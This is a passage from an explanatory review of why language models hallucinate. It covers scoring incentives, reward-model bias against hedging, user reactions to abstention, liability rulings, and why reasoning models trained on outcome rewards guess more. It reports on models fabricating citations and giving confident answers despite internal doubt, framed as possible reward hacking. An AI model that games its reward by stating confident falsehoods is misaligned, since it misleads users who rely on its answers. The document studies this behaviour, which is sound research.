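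Some of the information needed to apply a threshold was available, though. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and had an outside program apply the threshold. The program answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75%, and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it scored clearly better than the models' own decisions about whether to answer. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another about less popular subjects, the program scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

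These results do not refute the case for open rubrics, which are partly meant to expose models that cannot adjust how often they abstain. The larger commercial models in the *Nature* experiment did adjust somewhat, and Moon did not test any such models. But a high abstention rate under an open rubric does not by itself show that a model is applying the rule. Evaluators would also have to check that abstention rises with the penalty and that the model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

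### From an incentive to a cause

The proof and the experiment show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that this is why current models guess. In his December 2025 talk, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical", and the experiment added in the *Nature* version involved no training. To measure the effect of grading, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare their hallucination rates.

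Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, criticises Kalai and colleagues for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination without separating the two experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions asking for citations in law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. A model is unlikely to remember an obscure source and cannot know a nonexistent one, so if missing knowledge were the only cause, the model should behave similarly on both kinds of question. A difference would point to incentives.

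Naboulsi compared twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in the original pretrained ones. These results seem to fit the incentive account. However, Naboulsi had predicted before collecting the data that the increase would be concentrated on the questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest. It was not, and adding three more models did not change that result.

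Another, simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows a request for citations will produce more of them, including false ones. Naboulsi concludes that a reward for guessing is a possible but unproven cause. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, likewise lists "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random and measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary abstention on the same questions.

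Accuracy scores may push developers towards models that guess, but developers' choices are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the scores leave them no choice. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Google nearly halved Gemini's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro without an increase in accuracy.

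*Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post about the preprint's abstract and introduction, raises the related question of why the leading models hallucinate less even as their scores rise, if developers optimise for benchmarks that reward guessing. Part of the answer is that newer models know more. But they do not always guess less when they lack the answer. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was slightly higher than GPT-5's, which fits the incentive account reasonably well. The much lower rates of Google's Gemini 4 models count against that account if Google did not change how it rewards abstention, but not if it did.

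The post also points out that graders make mistakes. If human raters or reward models cannot recognise a plausible falsehood, training will reward it as if it were true. This incentive differs from the one Kalai and colleagues analyse, because the false answer earns full marks and would escape any penalty for wrong answers. Changing the scoring rule would not help unless the grader also became better at checking facts.

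### Hallucination tests that already existed

Tests that do not reward guessing are not new. TruthfulQA accepted "I have no comment" as truthful in 2022, and Wei and colleagues suggested penalising wrong answers when they introduced SimpleQA in 2024. Research on error penalties goes back to at least 1970. If scoring were the main problem, one might expect these tests to have solved it already.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a few hallucination tests cannot outweigh the rest. Model A might beat Model B on one hallucination test and still lose to it on nine other tests. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which their preprint cites, reported that researchers had not widely adopted hallucination benchmarks. Developers can also turn a hallucination test back into an accuracy test by publishing only the accuracy figure, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified.

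"Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore proposes stating penalties for wrong answers in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, rather than in more specialised tests. This is the newer part of the proposal. Adding a sentence to each question and changing the scoring formula takes far less work than writing a new test. But the people who run the main leaderboards would have to agree, and developers would have to treat the new scores as the important ones.

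Earlier tests weaken the argument in one respect. Developers could see from SimpleQA how often their models gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, and they could have rewarded abstention in their training without waiting for leaderboards to change. Many did not, and they may have felt pressure from public rankings, but they may equally have believed that customers prefer answers.

### Users who do not state a penalty

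Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose does not specify a penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that test questions with unstated scoring are closer to real use. They suggest that such questions could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be without being told, although it would be difficult to agree on how serious each error is.

A model might therefore learn to be careful in open-rubric tests and go on guessing everywhere else. The forum post raises the opposite possibility, that developers could train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. An open rubric with no penalty does something like this deliberately, by stating that guessing is acceptable on that test. Developers could then keep high accuracy scores and still make abstention the default in ordinary conversation, though the experiment doesn't show that they would.

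The three categories of correct, wrong and abstained also fail to capture the degrees of confidence people express in conversation. "I think it was 1987, but check" is more useful than a bare "1987" or "I don't know", yet a standard grader has to put it into one of the three. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and would like tests to reward well-judged hedging too.

### Whether incentives require self-knowledge

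Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that it assumes a model can tell what it knows. In their view, a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only continues patterns in text. It does not choose to guess, because it has no way to withhold output, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. On this view, better incentives could change the style of its answers but would not fix the underlying problem.

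They cite as evidence their "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This shows that an outside check can work where a suitable database exists, but not that it is the only method that can.

A model can generate the text "I don't know", so the claim that it cannot withhold an answer is mistaken. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn abstention as another pattern, but deny that it can tell when abstaining is appropriate.

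For many questions, experiments contradict the claim that language models have no internal signal of whether they can answer. Ferrando and colleagues found features for unknown names in Gemma 2, and boosting them made the model refuse to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o first had to answer every four-option question, and got 63.7% right. When it was then allowed to abstain, its confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times the effect of other factors, such as question difficulty. Training can use this signal, whether or not it counts as "self-knowledge".

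Their objection is stronger for errors that leave little signal inside the model, such as the "associated" errors that Cheang and colleagues studied. A penalty cannot train a model to decline such questions selectively if nothing inside the model distinguishes its errors from its correct answers. Incentives can therefore explain only part of the problem, even if they work as Kalai and colleagues suppose.

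### The researchers' ties to OpenAI

Three of the four researchers, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, worked at OpenAI during the project, and Zhang has since left. The fourth, Vempala, declared no competing interests. The OpenAI connection matters because the researchers place much of the responsibility on public leaderboards, and less on what companies choose to reward in training. OpenAI could settle much of the causal question by publishing how it rewards abstention, or by training two versions of a small model under different rules.

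Anyone can check the paper's mathematics, and the code for its experiment is public, so its connection to OpenAI is not a reason to doubt the mathematics or the scores. The results are also not especially flattering to OpenAI. When the prompt did not state how answers would be scored, GPT-5 gave 44 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's own announcements have also featured several of the benchmarks that the paper criticises.

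## Whether users and developers want models that abstain

Models may keep answering because users want answers, which is a simpler explanation than benchmark scores. A company that expects to lose customers over "I don't know" responses has a reason to let its model guess, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

Wei Xing, a machine learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, expected users to quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, a figure he considered conservative. His article, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, appeared in The Conversation in September 2025, soon after OpenAI released its preprint. He had seen something similar in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with confident ones, even when the confident readings turned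 out to be wrong.

Xing's second objection was that estimating uncertainty requires a model to evaluate several possible answers, which is expensive for a service that handles millions of questions a day. He thought the expense was worthwhile in fields such as medicine and finance, where a mistake can cost far more than the extra computation, but not for consumer chatbots.

### How much abstention, and at what cost

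The 30% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 with web search on typical ChatGPT requests, 4.8% of responses had a major factual error. If a system declined all of those, plus two sound responses for every bad one, it would decline about 14% of requests. Many errors are single claims within long answers, so a model could leave out or qualify the doubtful claim and answer the rest. On obscure or specialised questions, though, 30% might be too low.

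Methods differ in how much computation they add. Comparing several answers multiplies the computation, but a probe uses hidden states the model has already computed, and a model that has learned to decline does so in a few words. A model can also state its confidence as part of a normal answer. The methods that add little computation may be less accurate, but Xing's objection applies mainly to those that add a lot.

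His claim about users is harder to dismiss, partly because developers train models directly on what people say they like.

### How ratings can reward a confident tone

In one common form of post-training, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula turns the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that a rater would choose A:

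*P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If one answer leads by two points, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer it is about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to phrases such as "I'm not sure", the assistant can raise its score by dropping them, without learning any new facts.

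Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found such a penalty in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. By the formula above, a rater would prefer the plain reply to the hedged one more than 99% of the time.

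The human raters' bias against hedging was much weaker than the reward model's. In the data sets used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Some of this difference may not be bias, since a writer who hedges is more likely to be wrong. The reward model may have amplified a small difference, or the short test replies may have been too unlike its training data for its scores to be reliable.

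Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence scores to identical answers so that content could not affect the comparison. The reward models they tested consistently rated the copy with high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) above the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

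Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model further so that it rewarded high confidence on answers raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this reward model was better calibrated. On a set of school mathematics problems, its calibration error fell by 6.44 points and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Correcting the bias therefore did not make the model less capable, at least at that size.

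The bias persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four stronger ones, including the top model in a public ranking. The researchers compared answers phrased as "The answer is X" with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

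Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's hidden states that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions they judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected scores, and the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private. The experiments show how preference training could make a chatbot overconfident, but not how much of any commercial model's overconfidence comes from it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a compatible finding from a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

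### How users react to "I don't know"

These reward models compared confident answers with hedged ones, but an outright refusal to answer gets a worse reception. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (February 2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions and an AI system's replies. Some replies were correct and some were hallucinations the researchers had prepared. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals.

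Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They liked correct answers best, then hallucinations, then refusals, although they rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. On average, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than hallucinations, and answers of either kind scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. On a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, a hallucination would score roughly two-thirds. Training a model on such ratings would reward guessing even more strongly than binary grading does, because binary grading scores a wrong answer no higher than an abstention.

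Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When the system refused two times in 18, an explanation that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

Yet participants' overall opinion of the system hardly changed. After the session they rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and their intention to use it again. The combined ratings did not differ significantly between systems that refused 0%, 11% and 22% of the time. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were the exception, giving 0.41 points more to the system that never refused. They were also worse than others at telling correct answers from false ones.

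This is some evidence against Xing's prediction, but participants had no reason to care about the answers and no rival chatbot to switch to. The experiment was also unfair to refusing systems, because the researchers had replaced equal numbers of correct answers and hallucinations with refusals. Half of the answers given were therefore false in every group, and participants were right not to rate the refusing systems' answers as more accurate. A well-trained model would mostly withhold wrong answers, so users might come to trust the answers it did give.

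The World Bank has tried abstention in an assistant that people used for real work. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, which answers only from a library of more than 4,000 of the Bank's reports. When the reports do not support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

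Most of the interviewees welcomed the refusals. One researcher took them as a sign of gaps in the evidence and called "I don't know" half of the answer he was looking for. Others found the reply rude or saw it as a failing of the system, and one said they would turn to Google if the assistant kept refusing. Several of the researchers work for the World Bank, and people who had given up on the assistant were probably less likely to agree to an interview. Many interviewees also used ChatGPT or a similar tool for other tasks. They could accept a specialised assistant that often declined to answer because they had another one that rarely did. Users might be less patient with a general-purpose chatbot that declined as often.

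Hedged answers may be a better compromise, particularly when users have something to lose. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an AI helper. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. When the helper hedged only its wrong answers, after about 20 questions players relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones.

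Players also took the absence of a hedge as confidence. In a version without feedback, they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Early overconfidence hurt players' later choices more than early underconfidence did. When the helper gave five confident wrong answers early in the game, players made the right choice only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though its hedges were by then accurate. When it had instead hedged five correct answers, they recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players, but the result suggests that people value warnings when they bear the consequences of an error and find out about it. Paid raters who compare two answers usually don't bear those consequences or find out about the error.

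### Who pays for a false answer

Businesses whose chatbots serve customers can face such costs. *New sources of inaccuracy* lists Air Canada's chatbot among cases where false output had real consequences. The chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had not explained how the chatbot worked, so the case is evidence about liability, not about language models. A company that is liable for its chatbot's statements has good reason to prefer one that refers difficult questions to a person.

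Lawyers have had similar warnings. The two Manhattan lawyers whose brief cited cases ChatGPT had invented had to pay $5,000. But such penalties fall on the person who filed the document, not on the company that made the model. They affect developers only if lawyers respond by choosing more cautious tools. People who represent themselves are unlikely to compare hallucination rates before picking a chatbot.

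On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results (case 26 O 869/26). An overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court's interim injunction forbids Google to repeat the false claims about the two publishers who sued, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

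German law had long shielded search engines from direct liability for what other people's websites say. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the Munich court gave three reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews. The overviews use their own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Those unsupported claims are hallucinations in a grounded task. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources themselves.

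The ruling was not final when it came out, and Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management. Even if higher courts uphold it, its effect on abstention may be narrow. Google could comply by blocking overviews about these two publishers, without making its model more cautious about anything else. The case also concerned false claims that damaged a company's reputation, whereas no one is likely to sue over a wrong treaty date, which harms nobody in particular. Such liability gives developers much less reason to be careful about most of the facts in SimpleQA than about people and businesses.

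### What OpenAI says it wants

Developers' published aims favour abstention over error. In the Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. In one example, a user requests the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a model is unlikely to have memorised. The approved reply expresses uncertainty and recommends a suitable program. Giving a wrong hash breaks the guidelines even if the answer begins with "I believe", though omitting that hedge is worse.

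None of the other measures produces the same order:

| Measure | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Confident right, hedged right, no answer, hedged wrong, confident wrong |
| Binary grading | Right, then wrong and no answer tied |
| Satisfaction in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues | Right, wrong, no answer (hedged answers not tested) |
| Reward models tested by Fein and colleagues | Direct above hedged, even when both are wrong (no answer not tested) |

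The Model Spec does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A penalty of 0.01 points for an error would fit its ranking as well as a penalty of 9, but would hardly discourage guessing. OpenAI asks for more caution when a mistake could do more harm, but gives no threshold. It also discourages giving up too easily. On a hard mathematics problem, "This question is too hard for me" counts as a violation, as does a confident wrong solution.

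OpenAI's models have not always followed the ranking. GPT-5.5, for example, had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), an OpenAI post about testing how well its models follow the Model Spec, calls the document a "north star" and says the company is still bringing its systems closer to it. OpenAI may have trouble training the behaviour it wants, or it may give more weight to user satisfaction than the ranking implies.

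### How the demand and benchmark arguments differ

If models guess mainly because of benchmark scores, adding penalties for wrong answers to the leading benchmarks should make them abstain more in ordinary conversation too. If they guess mainly because users want answers, changing the benchmarks would not be enough. Developers could train a model to abstain when a question states a penalty and still let it guess when a user asks about a film or a medicine. In that case, a company's business products would probably also abstain more than its consumer chatbot, even when both use the same model.

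Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11% on AA-Omniscience, so neither accuracy benchmarks nor fear of losing users stopped Google from releasing a model that often abstains. But that test allows no web search, and the model would probably need to abstain much less often in a consumer product that can search. Its release is therefore weak evidence of how much abstention users will tolerate.

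A company could measure that tolerance directly by giving a random group of users a version that abstains more, then comparing how many in each group still use the product months later. The test would have to run long enough for users to discover some of the false answers, because until then a convincing hallucination satisfies them better than a refusal.

The two explanations also overlap. Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, rank models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers, so a high score partly reflects what users like. Penalties on coding or science benchmarks would not change those votes or remove the bias against hedging from the reward models that developers use in training. Developers would have to correct that bias separately, and experiments by Leng and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues suggest they could do so with few drawbacks.

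## Why some reasoning models hallucinate more

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated two to three times as often as the older o1 on questions about people. The increase is surprising because the chain of thought gives a reasoning model a chance to recall related facts and catch mistakes before it answers. The extra errors may come from long chains, in which case better reasoning makes models less reliable, or from the training rewards, which developers can change.

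### OpenAI's figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini

The figures come from the system card that OpenAI (2025) published with the two models on 16 April. PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, asks for publicly available facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI had shared no further details about it. The table shows results per 100 questions for PersonQA and SimpleQA. The "neither" rows are calculated from the others.

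| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA: hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| PersonQA: neither | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA: neither | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The card does not give the denominators. The two SimpleQA figures for o1 add up to 91 percent, which suggests that both are shares of all questions and that o1 declined to answer the rest. The "neither" rows for PersonQA are based on the same assumption.

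OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more correct claims and also more false ones. The PersonQA results fit this explanation well. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% and o3 to 80%, so o3 guessed far more often when it lacked the answer.

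OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini was that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. That accounts for the model's low accuracy but not for how many questions it attempted. A model that knew less than o1 should have declined more questions, yet o4-mini declined fewer than half as many. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the results.

All three are reasoning models, so the mere presence of a chain of thought can't explain why o3 did worse than o1.

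### Summaries with and without reasoning

Vectara had found a similar pattern in grounded tasks a few months earlier. Its *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers on Vectara's original set of about 1,000 short articles. The percentages are the shares of summaries that Vectara's detection program flagged.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
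|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8% |

The reasoning model did worse in every comparison, but the last two differences are only five or ten summaries, and they depend on the grader. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, pairs of language models graded the same summaries. R1 still did worse than V3, but the gap shrank to 1–1.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 did slightly better than GPT-4o.

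To test whether R1's chains were responsible, Vectara then gave V3 the chain R1 had written about each article and asked it to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, about the same as before. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. The cause probably lies in how R1 writes its final text, since the chains evidently did not contain errors that any model would copy.

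Many of R1's additions were true. For example, R1 called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show and *Rio* an animated film, although the articles mentioned neither fact. Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which the detector had flagged only one model's summary. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's were harmless additions of this kind, leaving 13 and 12 with more serious problems. Vectara concluded that R1 was "overhelping". The sample is too selective to give overall rates, but it suggests that R1's fourfold increase came mostly from failing to keep to the text and only partly from making more false statements.

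Other comparisons are mixed. The University of Hong Kong scored Grok 3 lower on controlling hallucination with thinking switched on (53) than without it (60). But TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* lists o3-mini, a reasoning model set to high effort, as the OpenAI model with the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's original articles, 0.8%. On the newer and harder articles, Vectara found rates above 10% for several reasoning models, including 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

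### A reward that never pays for abstaining

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, as in binary grading.

An example shows how this can train a model to guess. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, describe a common algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that in ten attempts at a question, a model abstains six times, answers wrongly three times and answers correctly once. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.1. The correct answer is 0.9 above average, and each of the other nine attempts is 0.1 below it. The algorithm makes each response more or less likely in proportion to these differences.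 Together, the four guesses gain 0.6 and the six abstentions lose 0.6, so the model will guess more often, even though three of its four guesses were wrong.

If none of the ten attempts is correct, every reward equals the average and the model does not change, whether it abstained ten times or made something up ten times. Li and Ng prove that a model can get stuck this way. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it never produces the right one by chance, so training does not correct it.

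Li and Ng's other theoretical argument is weaker. When correct answers are rare, most updates are zero and a few are very large. If a fraction *p* of answers is correct, the variance of an update is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the square of its average, or 99 times when *p* is 1%. They argue that the model must keep its answers varied to find the rare rewards, and that this variety leads to hallucination. Unstable training could do damage, but it does not explain why the errors are so often confident.

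### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the best controlled test of the reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

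Researchers measured abstention with problems that cannot be answered as stated. One was adapted from a puzzle in which someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The adapted version omits the fact that the numbers start at 1, so it has many solutions. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

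All four models abstained less often after training, though they had not been very cautious before it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. In some cases, the abstention rate fell by more than 80%.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often two of the models abstained on unanswerable questions and how accurate they were on ordinary school mathematics.

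| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained: word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Abstained: competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| Abstained: factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Correct: school mathematics | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |

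The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, did not resemble any of the training problems, so the new habit of abstaining carried over to another subject. Unlike the others, the smallest model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and it abstained reliably only at 30%.

The models lost some accuracy, mostly between 0 and 5 percentage points, but 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on a set of 40 competition problems. With half of the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%. Some of this loss may come from faulty training data. A language model had rewritten the problems to make them unanswerable, and about 13% of a sample failed a check by two of the researchers. Training on such problems could teach a model to give up on problems it could solve.

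All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment does not show whether a model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions would still have answered answerable ones. But it is strong evidence about the cause, because the models learned by the same algorithm and still wrote chains of thought, and changing what was rewarded on a tenth of the problems reversed the effect.

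### Tests on a wider range of questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some have a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and others leave out essential information. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The benchmark counts a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing.

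Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on questions they should have declined to answer. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where reasoning had made them more accurate, and they often made up information that was missing from the question.

One of the two, a version of Llama, was trained to imitate chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. That training did not reward correct answers, so such rewards could have affected the model only indirectly, through patterns it copied from R1.

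The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of post-training, so comparing the copies shows the effect of each stage. Training on example conversations and then on human preferences generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing information. The final stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced it. Results were similar for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They agree with the experiment by Shi and colleagues and extend it to a different family of models and a much wider range of questions.

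### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A model can express doubt in its chain of thought and still give a confident answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they graded the chains along with the final answers than when they graded the answers alone. Some of this doubt may have been habit, since one of the models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length. Including the chains also produced more false positives on answerable questions.

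*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. So at least some of these errors are not caused by a lack of information. A reward for definite answers could produce this behaviour, because it does not penalise doubt in the chain of thought as long as the model still guesses at the end.

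A reasoning chain can also create false confidence. A model might suggest a date, "check" it by recalling the same date, and treat the repetition as confirmation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists such spurious self-checking among the known patterns of hallucination in reasoning models, along with returning to an earlier mistaken step.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured how common two related failures were. In one, which they call flaw repetition, the model keeps going over the same faulty idea. Asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, one model repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space. In the other, the final answer contradicts the model's reasoning. One model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band in its reasoning,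 then named Fred Hager in its answer.

On SimpleQA, the worst of the three models examined showed flaw repetition in 17.8% of its wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.6%. For the best model, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Most wrong answers involved neither failure. Also, a model that repeats itself until it runs out of space gives no answer, which lowers its accuracy without misleading anyone.

### False claims inside the chain

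Longer chains of reasoning contain more claims, and each claim can be false. Li and Ng compared six pairs of models on three hallucination tests and found that the reasoning model in each pair did worse on all three. They then examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Each question required a choice between two answers, so a greater willingness to guess could not explain the errors. But selecting questions this way excluded any cases in which reasoning corrected a mistake.

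A false claim can also cause errors in the reasoning that follows it. *PHRBench* (2026) tests this by placing a hallucinated statement in the text that a model works from. Final accuracy fell by 7.7% on average and by 16.9% for GPT-5.2, the largest drop of any model tested. Stronger models lost more accuracy, perhaps partly because they had more correct answers to lose. The researchers supplied the false statements, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models produce them in their own reasoning.

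A reward based only on the final answer does not discourage false steps that happen to lead to the right result. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) provides a test of whether the length of the chain or the reward matters more. Among existing reasoning models, longer chains generally contained more fabrication, and even the most faithful model made up about one claim in seven. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for well-founded reasoning steps. It made up only 4.3% of its claims, although its chains were as long as before. Rewarding true claims during training therefore appears to matter more than limiting their number.

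### How the rest of the training matters

Reasoning models also differ in the rest of their training. Yao and colleagues sorted released models into three groups by how they were trained and compared each model with an ordinary one, usually the one it was built from. The table shows accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, which has easier questions, for one or two models from each group.

| Recipe | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
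|---|---|---|---|
| Example chains, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Example chains, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
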